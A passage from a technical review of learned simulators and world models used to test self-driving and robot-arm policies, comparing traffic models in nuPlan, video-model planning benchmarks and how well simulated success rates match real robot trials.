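A simpler remedy is to subtract a penalty from an action's score where the model is uncertain. Engineers often estimate this uncertainty from the disagreement between several separately trained models. If four models score an action at +3, 0, −2 and −3, the average is −0.5, and the penalty lowers it further. But the penalty also rules out good actions that the log does not contain, and models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In the earlier motorway example, where drivers merged only after the other car yielded, every model could predict with high confidence that merging always works.

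### Do better videos lead to better plans?

Many learned simulators now generate video, and developers often judge them by how good the video looks. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models help an agent act. At each decision, a policy proposes several plans, the video model predicts what the camera would record under each, and a scoring program picks one. The agent carries out all or the first part of the chosen plan, then plans again from what it observes.

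They used four closed-loop tasks, all in ordinary simulators:

- recognising an object that is partly hidden or at an awkward angle, after moving to see it better (551 trials)
- finding the place in a building where someone took a given photograph (144 trials)
- exploring a building to answer a question about it (184 questions)
- handling objects with a robot arm (four tasks with 50 trials each)

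In the recognition task, a policy based on a large vision-language model on its own succeeded in 50.3% of trials. Adding a video model raised this to between 55% and 65%. The video models that produced the most attractive video did not reliably help the most. Success was more closely related to controllability, Zhang and colleagues' term for how closely the generated view matches the real view after the same actions.

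So controllability also measures prediction error, specifically error in predicting the effects of actions. The visual-quality score came from two programs trained to match human preferences, and neither compared the video with what really happened. A sharp, well-lit video of the wrong room would score well but mislead the planner. The result is therefore not evidence against accuracy in general.

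Further training on recorded actions and views improved most of the models. For Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter model, it raised recognition success from 58.3% to 62.6% and success at finding the photographed place from 38.2% to 45.1%. Increasing the number of examples to 80,000 raised recognition to 63.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding this kind of data is more effective than starting from a better video generator. Runway Gen4, a commercial model that takes only text instructions, is an exception. It had the best recognition result, 64.8%, without this training. With 551 trials, each success rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so many of the differences between models are too small to mean much.

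More search also helped. When the researchers raised the average number of generated futures per trial from 3 to 11, recognition success with a smaller model, SVD, rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. This is consistent with the optimizer's curse, because the true value of the chosen action can rise even as the amount by which it is overestimated grows.

The gains in handling objects depended on the policy that proposed the plans. The vision-language policy succeeded in 44.5% of trials alone and 46.5% with the best video model, a difference of four trials in 200. With a weaker policy, the same video model raised success from 24.0% to 44.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gain with the stronger policy to the difficulty of predicting contact and friction, which their models often get wrong. But the larger gain with the weaker policy suggests that a video model can still help reject bad plans.

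### Video scores and robot success

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 video models on tasks for a two-armed robot. It averaged 16 automatic measures of each model's videos, including sharpness, smooth motion and physical plausibility, and compared this score with human judgements and with the model's performance in two practical uses. In one, a policy learned a task from 25 generated demonstrations. In the other, the video model planned the task by generating a video of it, which a second network converted into arm movements for a simulator to execute.

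The video score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the success of policies trained on the generated data, and 0.360 with success at planning. The two practical tests covered only six models, so neither of the last two correlations is statistically significant. The results give little reason to rely on video quality as a guide to planning success, but they don't show that it is irrelevant.

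| Source of training data, or planner | Policy trained on its data: bottle, bell | Model as planner: bottle, bell |
|---|---|---|
| WoW | 45%, 71% | 20%, 21% |
| Wan 2.2 | 15%, 41% | 12%, 20% |
| Vidar | 13%, 53% | 2%, 19% |
| RoboMaster | 7%, 68% | 8%, 20% |
| Genie Envisioner | 7%, 21% | 10%, 20% |
| TesserAct | 1%, 35% | 1%, 35% |
| Real demonstrations | 77%, 66% | – |

Genie Envisioner had the lowest scores of all 14 models for image quality, realistic contact and following instructions, but it planned better than Vidar on both tasks. Every model's plans did far worse than a policy trained on real demonstrations. Poor prediction may not be the only reason, because as Shang and colleagues describe the test, the model plans the whole sequence from the first image, so it cannot correct an early mistake.

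*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much perfect predictions would help. On the bottle task, the network that turns predicted futures into arm movements succeeded 66% of the time when it received the true future images, 32% when it received none, and 33% when it received future images in the wrong order. The network therefore uses the predictions, but it still fails about a third of the time when they are perfect, and a better video model could not fix those failures.

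They also extended three video models to predict what a touch sensor would record. Genie Envisioner's touch predictions scored higher than Vidar's on a measure of structural similarity (0.456 against 0.278). But when the robot had to plug in an HDMI cable, Genie Envisioner failed in all ten trials, while Vidar succeeded in seven and the third model, Wan 2.2, succeeded in all ten. The three models ranked in the same order on success as on predicting contact at the right time, which makes sense because the task depends on when the plug meets the socket. However, all three failed every trial at lifting a bottle, while a policy without a video model succeeded in eight out of ten.

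Jin and colleagues then trained policies by reinforcement learning inside seven learned simulators and tested the policies in the ordinary simulator, where they had not trained. The trained policies did better than the starting policy in all 42 combinations of simulator, task and reward, whereas severe model exploitation would have made them worse. On the bell task, success rose from 44% to as much as 75%, compared with 87% for a policy trained directly in the ordinary simulator. On the bottle task, it rose from 55% to as much as 71%, compared with 79% for direct training.

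These figures are somewhat inflated because Jin and colleagues report the best saved version of each policy, chosen by its success on the evaluation trials themselves. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, caused here by noise in the test rather than errors in the model. The smallest of the 42 rises, from 55.1% to 56.3%, could easily come from this selection. Each combination also had only one training run.

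There is much less evidence from real robots. In ten trials of reaching for, grasping and lifting a bottle, two policies trained in learned simulators made 25% and 30% of the possible progress, compared with 10% for the starting policy. For six video models used to plan or to generate training data, the correlation between success in the robot simulator and success on a real robot was 0.348 (p = 0.499), so the simulator results are little help in predicting which model would work best on the real robot. One of the six, CogVideoX, was among the weaker planners in simulation but the best at planning how to wipe a real table, succeeding in five of ten trials.

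## What does each kind of interactive simulation test?

Driving simulators differ in how much of the scene responds to the tested policy. The least interactive kind is a replay test. For example, the first version of NAVSIM simulates one plan while the surrounding traffic moves as it was recorded.

NAVSIM's second version adds a follow-up stage. Before any test begins, the organisers generate artificial camera images from positions that a car might reach by the end of its first plan, such as half a metre to the left of the human driver's path. The policy plans once from the real images and once from each artificial view. A follow-up plan counts for more if it starts close to where the first plan ended. Suppose a policy scores 1 from the centre of the lane and 0.4 from half a metre to the left. If its first plan ends near the left-hand position, its follow-up score will be close to 0.4. *Post-Training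 in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* calls this type of simulator "pseudo-closed-loop". The term fits because the policy receives the same artificial views whatever it does, and its first plan only changes how much each one counts.

Under continuous control, the policy drives for the whole trial. nuPlan, for example, updates the scene ten times a second. In its non-reactive mode, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also replay recorded traffic, filmed by roadside cameras at 15 junctions in Beijing. They selected 800 scenarios from 100 hours of video and placed them in copies of the junctions built in CARLA. They chose recorded traffic partly because simulating the reactions of so many road users would slow down large tests. They also consider existing models of reactive traffic immature, because these can behave erratically at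 busy junctions and there are no solid criteria for judging whether their interactions are realistic.

nuPlan's reactive mode replaces the recorded cars with ones that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). As *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes, each car starts from its recorded position and speed, then follows the centre of its lane. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react, because nuPlan's designers found their behaviour too hard to model.

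Finally, a trained network can control the traffic. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) adds a network called SMART to nuPlan. Every half second, SMART takes in the last second of movement in the scene, including the tested car's, and chooses each car's next movement from 1,024 standard ones. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into paths step by step. The model controls only the cars most involved with the tested one, judged by distance, speed and heading, and the rest follow their recorded paths.

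| Simulation | Failures it reveals | Failures it hides or invents |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, recorded traffic | Plans that soon hit something or leave the road | Hides drift and failed recoveries |
| One plan, then follow-up plans from artificial views | Failure to recover from a small displacement | Hides errors that take longer to build up; flawed images can invent failures |
| Continuous control, recorded traffic | Drift, missed turns, stalling | Hides inconsiderate driving; invents collisions when the car's timing differs from the human's |
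| Continuous control, IDM traffic | Poor responses to cars that slow down or stop | Hides difficulty with negotiation; invents conflicts with cars that can't see into the next lane |
| Continuous control, learned traffic | Difficulty with cars that change lanes, yield or refuse to yield | Hides or invents failures wherever the traffic model is wrong |

### What the policy receives as input

Any of these kinds of traffic can be combined with different sensor input. nuPlan gives the planner a list of exact positions and speeds. Hagedorn and colleagues point out that this makes simulation fast but means it cannot test perception. For example, a system that would fail to detect a pedestrian at dusk is still given the pedestrian's position and speed.

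The lists also have gaps, because they contain only what the recording car's sensors detected. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues report in the *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that vehicles can suddenly appear right in front of a simulated car and cause a collision. The elevated cameras used for DriveE2E reduce this problem because fewer objects block their view.

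CARLA produces camera images with a game engine, so it can test everything from the camera to the steering, although the artificial images can themselves cause failures.

AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey build a three-dimensional reconstruction of a real scene from recorded images, then render what the camera would see from wherever the policy has driven. These simulators look more like the real world, but they are still unfamiliar to policies. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four published planners in 433 AlpaSim scenes without training them there. The planners scored zero in 50% to 81% of the scenes. The researchers say these results reflect the simulator's unfamiliarity as much as the planners' quality.

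The software that carries out a plan can also cause failures. Lao Siji is a policy adapted from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, partly through training in AlpaSim. When its plans went directly to AlpaSim's controller, the car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes. The controller tracks planned positions without penalizing steering, so when a plan called for harder braking than the car could manage, the controller steered instead. Adding software that adjusts each plan's speed stopped the spins.

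### Early braking and cutting in

Suppose the tested car and the car behind it are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart. In the log, the tested car's human driver starts to slow down after two seconds, losing 2 m/s each second until the car reaches 12 m/s. The driver behind does the same one second later and ends up 12 metres behind.

The tested policy is more cautious and starts braking two seconds before the human did. In a simulation with recorded traffic, the car behind still brakes at its recorded time, now three seconds after the tested car. It hits the tested car after five seconds, travelling 4 m/s faster. A real driver who responded within a second, as this one did in the log, would again have ended up 12 metres behind.

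nuPlan deals with this by penalising only collisions that it considers the tested car's fault. These are collisions with something stationary, collisions between the car's front and a moving road user, and side collisions while the car is in a junction or in more than one lane. The rear-end collision doesn't count, so the cautious policy keeps its score. But the same rule also excuses a policy that brakes hard on an open road for no reason, which could cause a real accident. The comfort and progress scores might penalise that, though not as heavily as a collision.

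Waiting too long has the same effect. Gao, Liu and colleagues tried making their policy stop where the human had stopped, for as long as the human had waited, but found no measurable improvement in the AlpaSim score. One reason they give is that if the car then pulls away late, the recorded car behind runs into it.

A policy can cause a front collision by being earlier than the human driver was. Three versions of Lao Siji had 35 front collisions that were the policy's fault and for which the human's timing is known. The policy was ahead of the human in 31 of them, typically by two seconds. Many of the collisions were with crossing or oncoming traffic. Real drivers might have slowed down in some cases, but a policy that turns across their path is still partly at fault.

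Suppose the tested car moves into the next lane, 10 metres in front of another car, with both travelling at 20 m/s. This leaves the driver behind a gap of half a second. If that driver kept a steady speed in the log, the recorded car continues 10 metres behind. The cars don't collide, and nuPlan's time-to-collision measure ignores cars behind the tested one, so the manoeuvre can get a full score. nuPlan also doesn't penalise the tested car if it later slows down and the recorded car hits it from behind.

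With IDM traffic, the car behind doesn't react until the tested car is in its lane. Under the settings that Dauner and colleagues list for their own IDM planner, the safety margin at 20 m/s is 1 + 1.5 × 20 = 31 metres. If 20 m/s is also the car's target speed, its acceleration at a gap of 10 metres is

1 − 1 − (31/10)² = −9.6 m/s²

This emergency stop prevents the collision, and nuPlan again deducts nothing because its comfort score covers only the tested car. Hagedorn and colleagues warn that planners can exploit such passive traffic by driving aggressively.

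A learned traffic model may make the other car slow down before the tested car has finished changing lanes, or close the gap. But Hagedorn and colleagues have SMART choose the most probable movement every time, so that each test is repeatable. In the earlier motorway example, 60% of drivers yielded. If SMART gave yielding that probability, every simulated driver would yield, and a policy that always merged would succeed every time instead of 60% of the time. Choosing movements at random in proportion to their probabilities would avoid this, but testers would have to run each scene several times.

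### Why the recorded human scores only 80

When Dauner and colleagues fed the human driver's recorded path into nuPlan as if a planner had produced it, the path scored 100 in replay, 94 in closed loop with recorded traffic, and 80 with IDM traffic. Their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, scored 92 with IDM traffic, but that doesn't mean it drives better than a person.

The score of 100 only means that the recorded path matches itself. With recorded traffic, the path scores 94 for time to collision, 97 for keeping to the speed limit and 98 for staying in the drivable area. It loses points partly because human drivers speed and sometimes leave little room, and partly because the simulator's controller doesn't follow the path exactly, so the car drifts away from it.

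The planned path is the same with IDM traffic, so the change in traffic must account for the other 14 points. Suppose that, in the log, the car in front goes straight through a junction and the human follows. An IDM car in its place slows down for another IDM car that wasn't there in the log. A human driver would have braked, but the recorded path continues at the human's original speed and hits the IDM car in front, so the scenario scores zero.

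The score of 80 therefore reflects both how far the IDM traffic departs from the log and how poorly a fixed path performs in the changed traffic. It shows that IDM traffic doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the human drove, but it doesn't measure human driving ability.

The human path's score is also a poor measure of a simulator's realism. The path scores 94 in recorded traffic, which doesn't react to it at all. It might score lower in perfectly realistic traffic, because real drivers would not do exactly the same thing a second time, and a fixed path cannot adapt to the difference.

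The two learned traffic models change this score in opposite directions. With SMART, the human path scores 76 instead of 80. On a different set of scenarios, Peng and colleagues found that the human path scores 94 with their diffusion traffic and 76 with IDM. Both groups argue that their traffic is more realistic than IDM. The results probably differ because Peng and colleagues' traffic stays closer to the log, since only some of the cars react.

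### Grading learned traffic by its likeness to logs

The usual test for learned traffic simulators is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which grades realism by how probable the recorded future is under the simulated ones. Each entry simulates each scene 32 times, and the challenge compares these simulations with the recording on features such as the cars' speeds and their distances from each other and from the road edge. For example, if a recorded car slows to between 5 and 6 m/s, and the simulated car does so in 8 of the 32 simulations, the estimated probability is about 0.25. The realism score combines many such estimates.

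Hagedorn and colleagues give the results for SMART and IDM from the 2024 challenge.

| Realism score | IDM | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Speed and acceleration | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Interaction | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Position on the road | 0.56 | 0.86 |

SMART's advantage comes mostly from where it places cars on the road. Its advantage in interaction, which matters most for testing a planner, is much smaller.

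Each entry controls every car in the scene, including the one representing the automated vehicle. The score therefore measures how simulated drivers behave around a car that drives much like the human in the log. It doesn't measure how they respond to a planner that brakes for shadows or cuts in with 10 metres to spare, and the log contains no correct response to compare against in those cases. Rahmani and colleagues list validity under this kind of intervention among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation did not fully address.

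A model trained on a log like the one in the motorway example could learn that other drivers always make room and still score well. It would then make a reckless planner look safer than it is.

Learned traffic models are also subject to distribution shift. Pei, Shi and Shen (2026), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, note that most learned simulators are trained to match recorded scenes and often do worse in unfamiliar ones. A bad planner is likely to create such scenes.

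This makes one of Hagedorn and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They tested lane changes in real scenes with extra cars added. In the ten most crowded scenes, two learned planners, GC-PGP and PlanCNN, scored 61 with IDM traffic and 0 with SMART traffic, while PDM-Closed fell only from 62 to 46. They conclude that learned planners fail abruptly outside the conditions they trained in. But SMART had also learned from ordinary traffic, so some of the failures may come from the simulated drivers, and ten scenes is a very small sample.

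### Do simulators rank policies in the same order?

The 13 planners tested by Hagedorn and colleagues rank in nearly the same order with IDM traffic as with SMART traffic, although they say that IDM distorts the ranking. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.99 on ordinary scenarios and 0.98 on hard ones. SMART mostly lowers the scores, by up to eight points.

Results from the two learned traffic models differ much more from each other. This table gives scores on the hard scenarios, and the IDM column comes from Hagedorn and colleagues.

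| Planner | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Diffusion traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 | 74 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76 | 72 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68 | 63 | 76 |
| IDM planner (rules) | 62 | 55 | 57 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 59 | 58 | 73 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 43 | 41 | 46 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 41 | 38 | 56 |
| Recorded human path | 69 | 64 | 86 |

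PDM-Closed beats PlanTF by 16 points with SMART traffic but loses to it by 6 with diffusion traffic. Across the seven planners, the rank correlation between scores with the two kinds of traffic is 0.64. Differences in the groups' set-ups probably don't explain the disagreement, because their scores with IDM traffic are within two points of each other for every planner except Urban Driver.

Peng and colleagues conclude that their diffusion traffic gives learned planners a fairer test of how well they interact. The traffic may instead favour these planners because it stays close to the recorded behaviour they learned to imitate. *CaRL* (2025) reports that imitation planners score between 85 and 90 in nuPlan with recorded traffic but struggle to adapt to IDM traffic. The human path also scores much higher with recorded traffic than with IDM, so the diffusion results look rather like results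 with recorded traffic.

The disagreement may be limited to difficult situations. On an ordinary sample of scenarios, Peng and colleagues' eight planners rank in the same order with IDM traffic as with diffusion traffic. The hard scenarios are also a biased sample, chosen because PDM-Closed scored worst on them.

Gao, Liu and colleagues compared seven policies across three simulators that use reconstructed scenes.

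| Policy | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| garage | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| openpilot, without further training | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| UniAD | 0.119 | 0.327 | 4.6 |

Across the seven policies, the rank correlation is 0.71 between AlpaSim and Odyssey, 0.64 between HUGSIM and Odyssey, and 0.21 between AlpaSim and HUGSIM. With so few policies, any of these correlations could be due to chance. Lao Siji and garage rank in the top three in every simulator and are the only two policies that trained in AlpaSim's scenes. That training may have improved their driving in general or adapted them to reconstructed images.

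The comparison isn't entirely even because, on Odyssey, garage receives target points from the recorded route, and Lao Siji's training data includes logs from 68 of the 100 routes.

The simulators also differ in what they reward. On HUGSIM, the original openpilot often stalls, which helps it avoid collisions. It has the best collision-avoidance score of the seven, 0.819, but completes only 22% of the route on average.

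Even a large gap between two policies' scores may have little to do with their networks. Lao Siji leads garage by 0.133 on AlpaSim, but the lead comes from a rule that limits the car's speed according to the estimated position and speed of the vehicle in front. When the researchers bypassed this rule and passed Lao Siji's plans straight to the controller, its score fell to 0.785, about the same as garage's, and the number of scenes with an at-fault front collision rose from 15 to 76.

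Small differences in score can easily be noise. Gao, Liu and colleagues trained the final version of Lao Siji three times with different random seeds, and the three networks scored 0.908, 0.912 and 0.902 on AlpaSim. They disregard AlpaSim differences of less than 0.020 between averages of three networks, or less than 0.034 between single networks. On HUGSIM, a single network's score has a margin of error of about ±0.03, so the top three policies are effectively tied.

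These margins cover differences between trained networks and between scenes. They don't cover differences between repeated runs of one network in one scene, because each network drove each AlpaSim scene only once. Small changes within a scene can matter a lot. For example, a 4-degree rotation made cars fail turns they normally passed.

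## Can a learned simulator replace real trials when policies are compared?

Testing policies on real robots takes many hours of human work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that needed 100 hours for 2,500 trials. Hand-built simulators are cheaper to run, but engineers have to build every scene, and soft objects are hard to model. Several groups have therefore tried running the trials in simulators learned from videos of robots.

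Suppose a trial in a learned simulator tests whether a robot arm can pick up a banana and put it in a bowl.

1. Take a real image of the scene from each of the robot's cameras.
2. Feed the images to the policy, which outputs a short sequence of movements.
3. Feed those movements to the simulator, which generates the images that the cameras would record as the arm carried them out.
4. Feed the generated images to the policy, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the trial ends.
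5. Have a person or a vision-language model (a model that can answer questions about images) decide from the generated video whether the banana ended up in the bowl.

The developers repeat this from many starting scenes and compare the policy's success rate in the simulator with its rate on the real robot. If the two rates agree for enough policies, the developers can argue that the next policy doesn't need real trials. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, give a reason to expect this to work: every task and policy is subject to the same physical laws, so one simulator can learn from all the available recordings.

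Many policies need the measured positions of the robot's joints and gripper as well as images. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains its simulator to predict both. When a real gripper closes on a banana, its fingers stop at the banana's width, so the measured position shows that it is holding something. A simulator that just returned the last command would report the gripper as fully closed, as it is after a miss.

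### Where the actions come from

Developers use three different tests to validate these simulators, and only one of them follows the procedure above.

- **Frame prediction.** The simulator receives recorded images and the recorded action, and the developers compare its next images with the recorded ones.
- **Action replay.** The simulator receives one real starting image and all the actions from a recorded trial. It has to continue from its own images, but the actions are fixed.
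- **Closed loop.** The policy chooses each action after receiving the generated images.

Suppose the banana slips out of the gripper in the generated video but not in the real trial. In frame prediction, the error disappears at the next step because that step starts from a real image of the gripper holding the banana. Under action replay, the arm still moves to the bowl with an empty gripper. In closed loop, the policy may reach for the banana again, or it may behave oddly because the generated banana looks unlike anything in its training data. Only the closed-loop test measures how the policy reacts to generated images.

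Action replay also can't save any real trials, because the actions come from the trial whose result the simulator is supposed to predict. The actions can even reveal the result. A robot that misses the banana may reach down again, while one that has grasped it moves to the bowl, so a simulator could get many results right without modelling the grasp well. But replay is a cleaner test of the simulator's physics, because every generated trial has a real counterpart with identical actions.

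Tests of frame prediction can miss serious faults. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) scored their simulator on recorded actions before and after a second stage of training. A standard measure of similarity to the real images rose slightly, from 22.66 to 23.06, and a broader video-quality score fell slightly, from 72.84 to 72.51. They then altered the recorded actions so that some grasps would miss, and had three people check the generated videos. The share of videos showing an implausible interaction, such as an object rising with a gripper that had missed it, fell from 48% before the second stage to 6% after it.

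Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, report the highest correlation with real success rates, 0.983, for a simulator called HF-WM. They tested it by action replay. They took 90 sessions in which each of six policies had controlled a real robot, and gave the simulator the first image and the policy's actions from each trial. Li and colleagues also used action replay, but they compared their results with those from RoboTwin 2.0, a hand-built simulator, so their correlation doesn't measure agreement with real robots.

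Wang and colleagues compared a closed-loop test with real trials. Only the first images came from the real robot, and the policy and simulator then took about 25 turns each. They tested two other simulators, Ctrl-World and Cosmos 3 Nano, in the same way.

| Simulator | Source of the actions | Policies, tasks and trials | Judge of generated videos | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
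| ProWorld | Policy responding to generated images | 3 policies, 4 tasks, 200 real trials | Vision-language model | 0.95 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | As for ProWorld | As for ProWorld | As for ProWorld | 0.67 |
| Ctrl-World | As for ProWorld | As for ProWorld | As for ProWorld | 0.33 |
| HF-WM | Recorded real trials | 6 policies, 90 sessions, 540 real trials | GPT-5 | 0.983 |
| DreamTrue | Recorded RoboTwin trials | 4 policies, 3 tasks, 240 simulated trials | People | 0.964 |
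| Ctrl-World | Recorded RoboTwin trials | As for DreamTrue | People | 0.860 |

Ctrl-World's correlation is 0.86 under action replay and 0.33 in closed loop. We would expect such a gap if replay is easier, but the tests also used different robots, tasks and judges. ProWorld's lead over the other two simulators in its test may be partly due to fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ProWorld on recordings of the target robot doing the target tasks, and they don't mention doing this for the other two.

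Wang and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test with two policies on six harder tasks from RoboChallenge, a public platform that tests policies on real robots. Most of these tasks took more than 80 turns, and people judged the results. They report that the success rates in the generated trials follow the platform's official ones.

Quevedo and colleagues also ran closed-loop trials with their method, WorldGym, but compared the results with those from LIBERO, another hand-built simulator. In tests with real-robot data, they checked only whether generated videos resembled recorded ones and whether the arm followed simple commands, such as moving in one direction or opening the gripper.

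Ma and colleagues built the largest closed-loop comparison, a benchmark called WMBench. It has eight tasks and 2,989 recorded real trajectories, about half produced by policies and half by people operating the robot remotely. More than 100 teams submitted simulators to a public challenge. Ma and colleagues report analysing 324,000 generated "rollouts", but these are short segments. Each complete trial contains 20 to 30 of them, so the total is roughly 11,000 to 16,000 trials.

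People scored each generated trial from 0 to 3. A trial gets 3 if it has the same result as the real one and looks right, 2 if the result matches but the video is flawed, 1 if the result is wrong but the video is stable, and 0 if both are bad. An average of these scores would be hard to interpret. A simulator that always gets the result right but makes flawed videos would average 2, the same as one that makes excellent videos but gets the result right only half the time, which is about as often as guessing would.

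All of these results come from the groups that built the simulators. Ma and colleagues, for example, say that their simulator, GigaWorld-1, beats strong competitors by 14.9% on their main measure of agreement with real results. Google DeepMind built both the video model and the policies evaluated in its 2025 report, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*.

### Ranking policies and predicting their success rates

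A simulator needs to rank policies correctly if a team is using it to choose between them, and to predict a policy's success rate accurately if the team is deciding whether that policy is reliable enough to use. It can do either without the other.

Mean maximum rank violation measures how badly a simulator misranks policies. Tu and colleagues take it from SIMPLER, an earlier project on testing real-robot policies in simulation. For K policies, it is

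(1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| · [1 if the simulator orders i and j wrongly, otherwise 0]

where sᵢ is the real success rate of policy i. For each policy, the formula finds the misordered pair with the largest real difference, then averages these differences over the policies. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore costs little, while putting a bad policy above a good one costs a lot. The following example uses three invented policies and three invented simulators.

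| | Policy P | Policy Q | Policy R | Average error | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 20% | 50% | 55% | – | – |
| Simulator 1 | 40% | 70% | 75% | 20 points | 0 |
| Simulator 2 | 20% | 55% | 50% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Simulator 3 | 50% | 20% | 55% | 20 points | 20 points |

Simulators 1 and 3 have the same average error, but simulator 1 is good enough for choosing a policy. Simulator 2 predicts the rates best but would lead the team to pick Q, which is 5 points worse than R.

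HF-WM does well on both measures. Its predicted success rates are off by 2.4 percentage points on average, and its rank violation is 0.002, or 0.2 points. The published rank correlations imply that it ordered 13 of the 15 pairs of policies correctly. Of the other two pairs, it predicted a tie for one whose real results differ by one success in 90, and a difference for one that tied in the real trials. That one success accounts for the whole rank violation, since 1/90 divided by six policies is about 0.002.

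A simulator can closely match the real success rate while getting many individual trials wrong, because opposite errors cancel out. In Li and colleagues' test, 96 of the 240 trials succeeded in RoboTwin. DreamTrue showed success in 12 trials that failed in RoboTwin and failure in 11 that succeeded, so its success rate was only 0.4 percentage points too high despite 23 wrong trials. Ctrl-World showed success in 26 trials that failed and failure in 13 that succeeded, which made its success rate 5.4 percentage points too high.

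A high correlation doesn't always mean that the simulator ranks the policies correctly either. ProWorld calculates its correlation over 12 combinations of policy and task, and some tasks are easier than others for every policy. Suppose three policies succeed 5%, 10% and 15% of the time on a hard task, and their success rates are 25, 50 and 75 points higher on three easier ones. A simulator that reverses the order on every task, predicting 15%, 10% and 5% on the hard one, would rank the worst policy first every time. The correlation over the 12 combinations would still be 0.96, because the simulator correctly predicts which tasks are easier.

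ProWorld may not make such mistakes, but a correlation of 0.95 can't rule them out. A separate correlation for each task would test the ranking of policies directly, but it would be very unreliable with only three policies per task. HF-WM's correlation does test the ranking directly, because each of its six success rates covers the same 90 sessions.

### How uncertain is a correlation over six policies?

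Statisticians usually compute a confidence interval for a correlation r by first converting it to

z = ½ · ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For n independent points that roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution, the 95% interval for the Fisher-transformed correlation z is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3). Converting the endpoints back gives an interval for the correlation itself. With six policies, the margin on z is 1.96/√3, or about 1.13.

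| Simulator | Points | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HF-WM | 6 | 0.983 | 0.84 to 0.998 |
| An invented simulator | 6 | 0.80 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| ProWorld | 12 | 0.95 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Ctrl-World, closed loop | 12 | 0.33 | −0.30 to 0.76 |

HF-WM's correlation is high enough to be convincing even with six policies, at least for policies like these. But a correlation of 0.80 over six policies would be compatible with no relationship. The same calculation suggests that ProWorld followed the real success rates better than Ctrl-World did, but the intervals for these two are probably too narrow, because the 12 points share three policies and four tasks and so aren't independent.

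Running more trials per policy makes each policy's measured success rate more accurate but doesn't increase the number of policies compared. The 540 real trials behind HF-WM's result give good estimates for six policies, but no evidence about a seventh of a different kind. The policies also need to differ in quality. If all six succeeded in between 40% and 45% of real trials, the rank violation could not exceed 5 percentage points, however badly the simulator ranked them.

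Ranking very few policies correctly is also weak evidence. Quevedo and colleagues tested three versions of one policy, each with a different amount of random noise added to its actions. Their simulator ranked the three correctly, but a random guess would do so one time in six.

### Why missed grasps turn into successes

Wang and colleagues trained ProWorld with and without examples of failure. They fitted a straight line to the results of each version, in percentages:

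without failures: predicted success = 0.76 × real success + 18.41

with failures: predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.53

According to these lines, a policy that always fails on the real robot would succeed in 18% of the trials generated by the version without failure data, and in about 11% of those generated by the version with it. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, because it doesn't measure whether predictions are too high overall. The bias also depends on how good the policy is. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time on the real robot, both versions predict too low a rate, 87% without failure data and 84% with it.

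Chance may explain some of the 11%. If Wang and colleagues divided their 200 real trials evenly, each combination of policy and task had about 17. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all 17 trials about one time in six, so some of the policies with a measured success rate of zero may be able to succeed occasionally.

But training data can also cause this optimism. Most robot recordings are of successful demonstrations, in which the arm lifts only after the gripper has closed properly on the object, so the object nearly always rises with the gripper. The simulator learns that lifting the gripper raises the object, whether or not the fingers are around it. The motorway log had the same problem, because drivers merged only after another car had yielded.

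Even a simulator whose predictions depend on the fingers can overestimate success. Suppose the generated image just before a lift is slightly blurred, and such an image is ten times as likely after a missed grasp as after a good one. If only 1% of the lifts in the training data follow a miss, the odds of a miss given the blurred image are 10 × 1/99, and a perfectly calibrated simulator would generate a successful lift 91% of the time. If 30% of the lifts follow a miss, the figure would be only 19%. The 91% is correct for the skilled demonstrators in the data but much too high for a clumsy policy.

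*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) adds that small errors at the moment of contact can grow until the rest of the video shows a success like those in the training data.

They deal with this by letting a robot play. A vision-language model looks at the scene and proposes a task, such as pushing or stacking an object, and a general-purpose policy attempts it. Varying the wording of the instructions makes the policy behave less predictably and produces more misses, slips and collisions. The robot can run unsupervised for up to eight hours, including overnight.

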